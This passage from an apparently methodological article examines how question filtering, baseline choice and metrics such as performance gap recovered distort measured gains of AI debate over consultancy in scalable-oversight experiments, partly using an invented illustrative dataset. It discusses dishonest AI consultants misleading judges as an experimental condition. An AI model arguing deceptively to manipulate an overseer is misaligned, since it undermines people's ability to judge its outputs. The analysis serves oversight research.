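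If the experimenter uses the selection run as the baseline, the judge starts from 0% and debate appears to gain 64 points. That figure is wrong because it doesn't measure debate's effect on any set of questions. A protocol that added nothing would appear to gain 41 points in the same comparison.

The 625 questions the judge answered correctly in the selection run would produce the opposite error. In new runs, the judge scores 75.4% on these questions without a debate and 84.8% after one, a gain of 9.3 points. If the experimenter used the selection run's score of 100% as the baseline, debate would appear to lower the score by 15 points. The two errors cancel out if the experimenter keeps all the questions, so using the selection run as the baseline distorts the result only when the experimenter discards the questions the judge got right.

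In the last row, the experimenter uses weaker wrong answers, so half of the guess questions and two-thirds of the misleading ones become known. Accuracy after debate rises from 77% to 85%, but debate's gain over the naive baseline falls from 14.5 points to 6. Someone who compared only the accuracies after debate would think the debates had improved.

### Measuring the gain as a share of the gap

A 10-point gain means more when the judge could have gained at most 12 points than when it could have gained 50. Khan and colleagues therefore also report *performance gap recovered* (PGR), a measure they took from research on training strong models with weak supervisors:

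PGR = (protocol accuracy − naive accuracy) / (expert accuracy − naive accuracy)

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0% if a protocol adds nothing and 100% if the judge does as well as one who has read the text. Debate's PGR was about 60% on a set of 400 questions. With stronger judges, debate's lead over the other protocols grew, while consultancy's PGR shrank.

To calculate PGR for the invented set, suppose an expert judge scores 95% on correctly labelled questions and 5% on mislabelled ones.

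| Questions and baseline (illustrative) | Debate minus naive | Expert minus naive | PGR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 14.5 | 28.0 | 52% |
| Judge failed once, new baseline | 23.1 | 45.7 | 51% |
| Judge failed once, selection run as baseline | 64.1 | 86.6 | 74% |
| Known questions only | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

Filtering on failures raises debate's gain by more than half but barely changes PGR, because the gap to the expert grows almost as much as the gain. PGR stays nearly the same here because debate closes roughly half of the gap on both guess questions (56%) and misleading ones (47%). If debate raised accuracy on misleading questions only to 30% instead of 55%, the same filter would increase the gain from 11 points to 15 but reduce PGR from 38% to 33%, so whether debate appeared to work better on the filtered questions would depend on the measure.

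PGR also doesn't correct for a bad baseline. If the selection run is used as the baseline, a protocol that adds nothing would have a PGR of 47%.

The expert score affects PGR as much as the naive score does. Khan and colleagues' human judges scored 60% in the naive condition and 88% with debate. PGR is then 97% if experts score 89%, the researchers' lower bound, and 70% if they score 100%. A stricter filter on the labels can therefore lower PGR by raising the expert score, even if the debates and the naive score stay the same.

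PGR becomes unstable when the gap between the judge's accuracy alone and with the text is small. If a judge scores 92% alone and 95% with the text, one more correct answer in 100 after debate changes PGR by 33 percentage points. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026), a study of how models recognise an author's style, uses a percentage of the same form and warns that tiny changes can produce enormous values when the denominator is near zero, so its main results use a different measure. Debate researchers can avoid the problem by publishing all three accuracies beside the ratio.

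Closed-book questions need a different topline because they have no hidden text for an expert judge to read. The debaters' own accuracy is one option, but a judge who hears both sides might be more accurate than the debaters, which would put PGR above 100%.

### Does comparing with consultancy avoid these problems?

Comparing debate with consultancy is safer, as long as both protocols use new runs. In the invented set, debate beats consultancy by 11.7 points on the 375 failures, whichever naive baseline the experimenter uses.

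An experimenter who uses a consultancy run to select questions can't reuse that run's score when comparing consultancy with debate. On the 325 questions that the judge got wrong after a consultancy, debate beats consultancy by 10.5 points in new runs, but appears to beat it by 65 points when compared with the run used to select the questions.

Even with new runs, a filter can change the two comparisons by different amounts or in opposite directions. The table estimates this by applying the rates at which human judges switched answers in Rahman and colleagues' experiment to groups with different starting accuracies. Those rates were 45% to the right answer and 15% to the wrong one after debate, and 46% and 31% after consultancy.

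| Right before the protocol | Right after debate | Right after consultancy | Debate's gain over the start | Debate minus consultancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 61% | 55% | +21 points | +6 points |
| 62% (close to the actual figure) | 70% | 60% | +8 points | +9 points |
| 80% | 77% | 64% | −3 points | +12 points |

If the switching rates stayed the same, harder questions would increase debate's measured advantage over the judge's starting accuracy but reduce its advantage over consultancy. Debate would stop helping at a starting accuracy of about 75%, or 69% with the switching rates from the three debate groups of Carro and colleagues.

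The rates probably wouldn't stay the same. On harder questions, more of the judges who start with the right answer are guessing, so they are easier to talk out of it. The table therefore can't predict the result of a new experiment. But it is based on real judges' behaviour, and its result is the opposite of the one from the invented set, where the failure filter increased debate's advantage over consultancy. So experimenters can't assume they know whether the filter will increase or reduce that advantage.

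Carro and colleagues chose an even mix of judges with true and false general beliefs. This makes their conditions easier to compare, but the average gain applies to an evenly divided group, and the public may be less evenly divided on a particular topic.

Some questions also suit one protocol better than the other. Khan and colleagues found that human judges' accuracy varied less from question to question with debate than with consultancy. Most of the variation under consultancy came from dishonest consultants, so changing the questions will probably change the consultancy score more than the debate score.

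The correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations in 26% of the debates that these judges got wrong and 5% of the consultancies they got wrong. Judges were wrong after 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies, so these errors make up about 3% of all debates and 1% of all consultancies. Removing such questions could widen debate's advantage by about 2 percentage points at most. Choosing questions that need a lot of context probably narrows it, because a single quotation is less likely to settle them.

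### Is consultancy itself a fair baseline?

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object to both usual comparisons. If the experimenter hides a text, the naive judge has less information than the debate judge, so beating the naive baseline is easy. Beating consultancy with assigned answers may only confirm that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time. They think this is worth knowing but say it doesn't help researchers find the best protocol.

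Their alternative is the *agent score difference*, which measures how much better a model does by arguing for the true answer than for the false one. In its simplest form, it is

log p(true) − log p(false)

where p(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer after the model has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives the false answer after the model has argued for that. The naive judge also gets a score, because the model does better by arguing for whichever answer the judge already favours.

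For their experiment, they replaced the logarithms with Brier scores, which are based on squared errors and can't become infinite. The difference then simplifies to 2 × [p(true) − p(false)], which makes it possible to convert the published scores into the judge's average probability for the correct answer, assuming that consultants argue for each answer equally often:

| Protocol, on 100 grade-school maths problems | Published score difference | Judge's average probability for the correct answer |
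| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive judge | 1.24 | 81% |
| One argument for one side, no questions | 1.23 | 81% |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 57% to 59% |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 84% to 86% |

Debate's advantage is 25 to 29 points over consultancy but only 3 to 5 over the naive judge, because consultancy left the judge much worse off than no help at all. A single argument did not cause this harm, so the researchers suspect that talking to the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. They used only one judge model, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one might have been harder to manipulate.

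Who chooses the consultant's answer can even change which protocol wins. When Kenton and colleagues let the model choose, judges were more accurate with consultancy than with debate on the tasks with a hidden text. The model chose correctly on 88% of those questions, so a judge could do well by believing it. This result comes from the same transcripts as debate's win over assigned consultancy, except that the researchers kept only those in which the model had argued for the answer it would have given itself.

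### Keeping questions on which the experts disagree

An experimenter can also select questions by the experts' answers. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* uses questions that two expert models answer differently, one of them correctly. It compares standard debate with a protocol in which the models look for the source of their disagreement and may change their minds. Judges were right 62.1% of the time with the new protocol and 49.2% with debate.

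This filter keeps only questions that exactly one of the two experts answered correctly in the selection run, so their average accuracy in that run is 50%. A judge who chose between their answers by tossing a coin would do about as well as the judges did with debate. The low score is therefore weak evidence of how debate would perform on an ordinary mix of questions, where strong models usually agree.

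The experts' answers can also regress to the mean. Suppose each expert answers a certain question correctly 80% of the time. Two independent answers will disagree 32% of the time, and the experimenter will keep the question when they do. If both experts then answered again, each would be right 80% of the time instead of 50%. A protocol that lets experts change their answers could benefit from this, while debate with fixed positions can't. On questions that the experts usually get wrong, answering again would lower their accuracy. To measure the effect, an experimenter could have each expert answer again without reading the other's argument.

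Comparing debate with a naive baseline can also exaggerate its advantage if the naive judge sees more options than the debate judge. A judge guessing among four options will score 25% on average. If two experts then argue for different options, and the judge is told that one of them is right, it can score 50% by guessing between the two, without reading either argument. The naive judge should therefore see the same two answers as the debate judge.

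### Which way each choice pushes the result

In the table below, "measured" means that an experiment compared the alternatives, sometimes only once. "Derived" means that the direction of the effect follows from arithmetic under stated assumptions. "Conjectured" means that the direction is plausible but nobody appears to have tested it.

| Choice | Effect on debate's advantage over the naive baseline | Effect on debate's advantage over consultancy |
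| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep questions the judge failed, with a new baseline | Usually larger, and real for those questions (derived) | Larger or smaller (derived) |
| Keep questions the judge failed, with the selection run as baseline | Much too large (derived) | No bias if both protocols use new runs (derived) |
| Keep questions a consultant fooled the judge on, and reuse that run | Probably larger (derived) | Much too large (derived) |
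| Keep questions that hurried readers failed | Probably larger (conjectured) | Unknown |
| Require questions to need a lot of context | Unknown | Slightly smaller (conjectured) |
| Leave wrong labels in | Smaller (derived) | Smaller if debate leads judges to the truth more often (derived) |
| Use random instead of tempting wrong answers | Usually smaller (derived) | Usually smaller (conjectured) |
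| Let the dishonest side concede | Larger (derived) | Larger or smaller (derived) |
| Hide a text from the judge | Larger (measured) | Debate wins with or without a hidden text (measured); effect on the margin unknown |
| Give the naive judge more options than the debate judge | Too large (derived) | None (derived) |
| Let the consultant choose its answer | None | Smaller, and sometimes reversed (measured) |
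| Use a stronger judge | Larger with a hidden text, mixed without one (measured) | Larger with a hidden text, but smaller for one set of closed-book transcripts (measured) |
| Use a judge that has memorised some answers | Smaller, or larger if only a transcript prompts recall (derived) | Usually smaller (derived) |

These effects interact. In the invented set, removing questions with wrong labels increases debate's gain over the naive baseline by 1.6 points if the experimenter keeps all the other questions, but by 4 points after the failure filter, which raises the share of questions with wrong labels.

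### What a paper should report

Readers can correct for many of these effects if a paper provides enough information. Five kinds would help most, and existing studies already provide some of them.

1. **The code that selects the questions.** A phrase such as "the hard subset" can describe several different filters. Khan and colleagues and Carro and colleagues have both released code, and Carro and colleagues have also released their data. The release should include a list of the final questions and the wrong answer used for each.

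2. **The number of questions left after each step.** Khan and colleagues list their five conditions and the size of each final set, but not how many questions each condition removed. Since QuALITY's votes are public, someone else could work this out. Elasky and colleagues report that they sampled 1,000 programming problems and had 976 left after removing those that timed out. They also compare protocols only on questions for which every protocol produced a valid result. Otherwise, one protocol could look better just because it had failed to finish the hardest questions.

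3. **Results before and after filtering.** None of these studies appears to report debate's advantage on both the full set and the filtered one. Running debates on every rejected question would be expensive, but a random sample would do. In the invented set, an experimenter who knew that debate gained 23.1 points on the 375 failures and 9.3 on a sample of the 625 successes could combine them to recover the overall gain of 14.5.

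4. **Results with a second rule for choosing the wrong answer.** The experimenter could run the same questions with the best distractor and with a random one. In their one-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues came close to this by reporting accuracy separately for wrong answers selected in different ways. The naive baseline, consultancy and debate all need new runs with the second wrong answer, because changing it creates a different two-option question.

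5. **Accuracy by difficulty.** The experimenter could divide the questions into bands by the judge's naive accuracy over several runs, then take each band's baseline from separate runs. Existing studies split their results in other ways. Kenton and colleagues show each of their nine tasks separately, Rahman and colleagues split judges by their views and by whether the consultant agreed with them, and Carro and colleagues found that judges who began with less confidence gained more from debate. Elasky and colleagues separate right solutions from wrong ones, and found that debate's largest gains came on the wrong ones.

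Small question sets limit how finely an experimenter can divide the results. With 47 questions in three bands, each band has about 16, and a score based on one judgement per question has a margin of error of roughly 25 percentage points. Several judges per question would reduce the noise from individual judges, but each band would still depend on about 16 stories. With 400 questions, the margin falls to about 8 or 9 points. That is small enough to detect a 23-point gain in one band, but not to distinguish a 10-point advantage over consultancy from a 6-point one.
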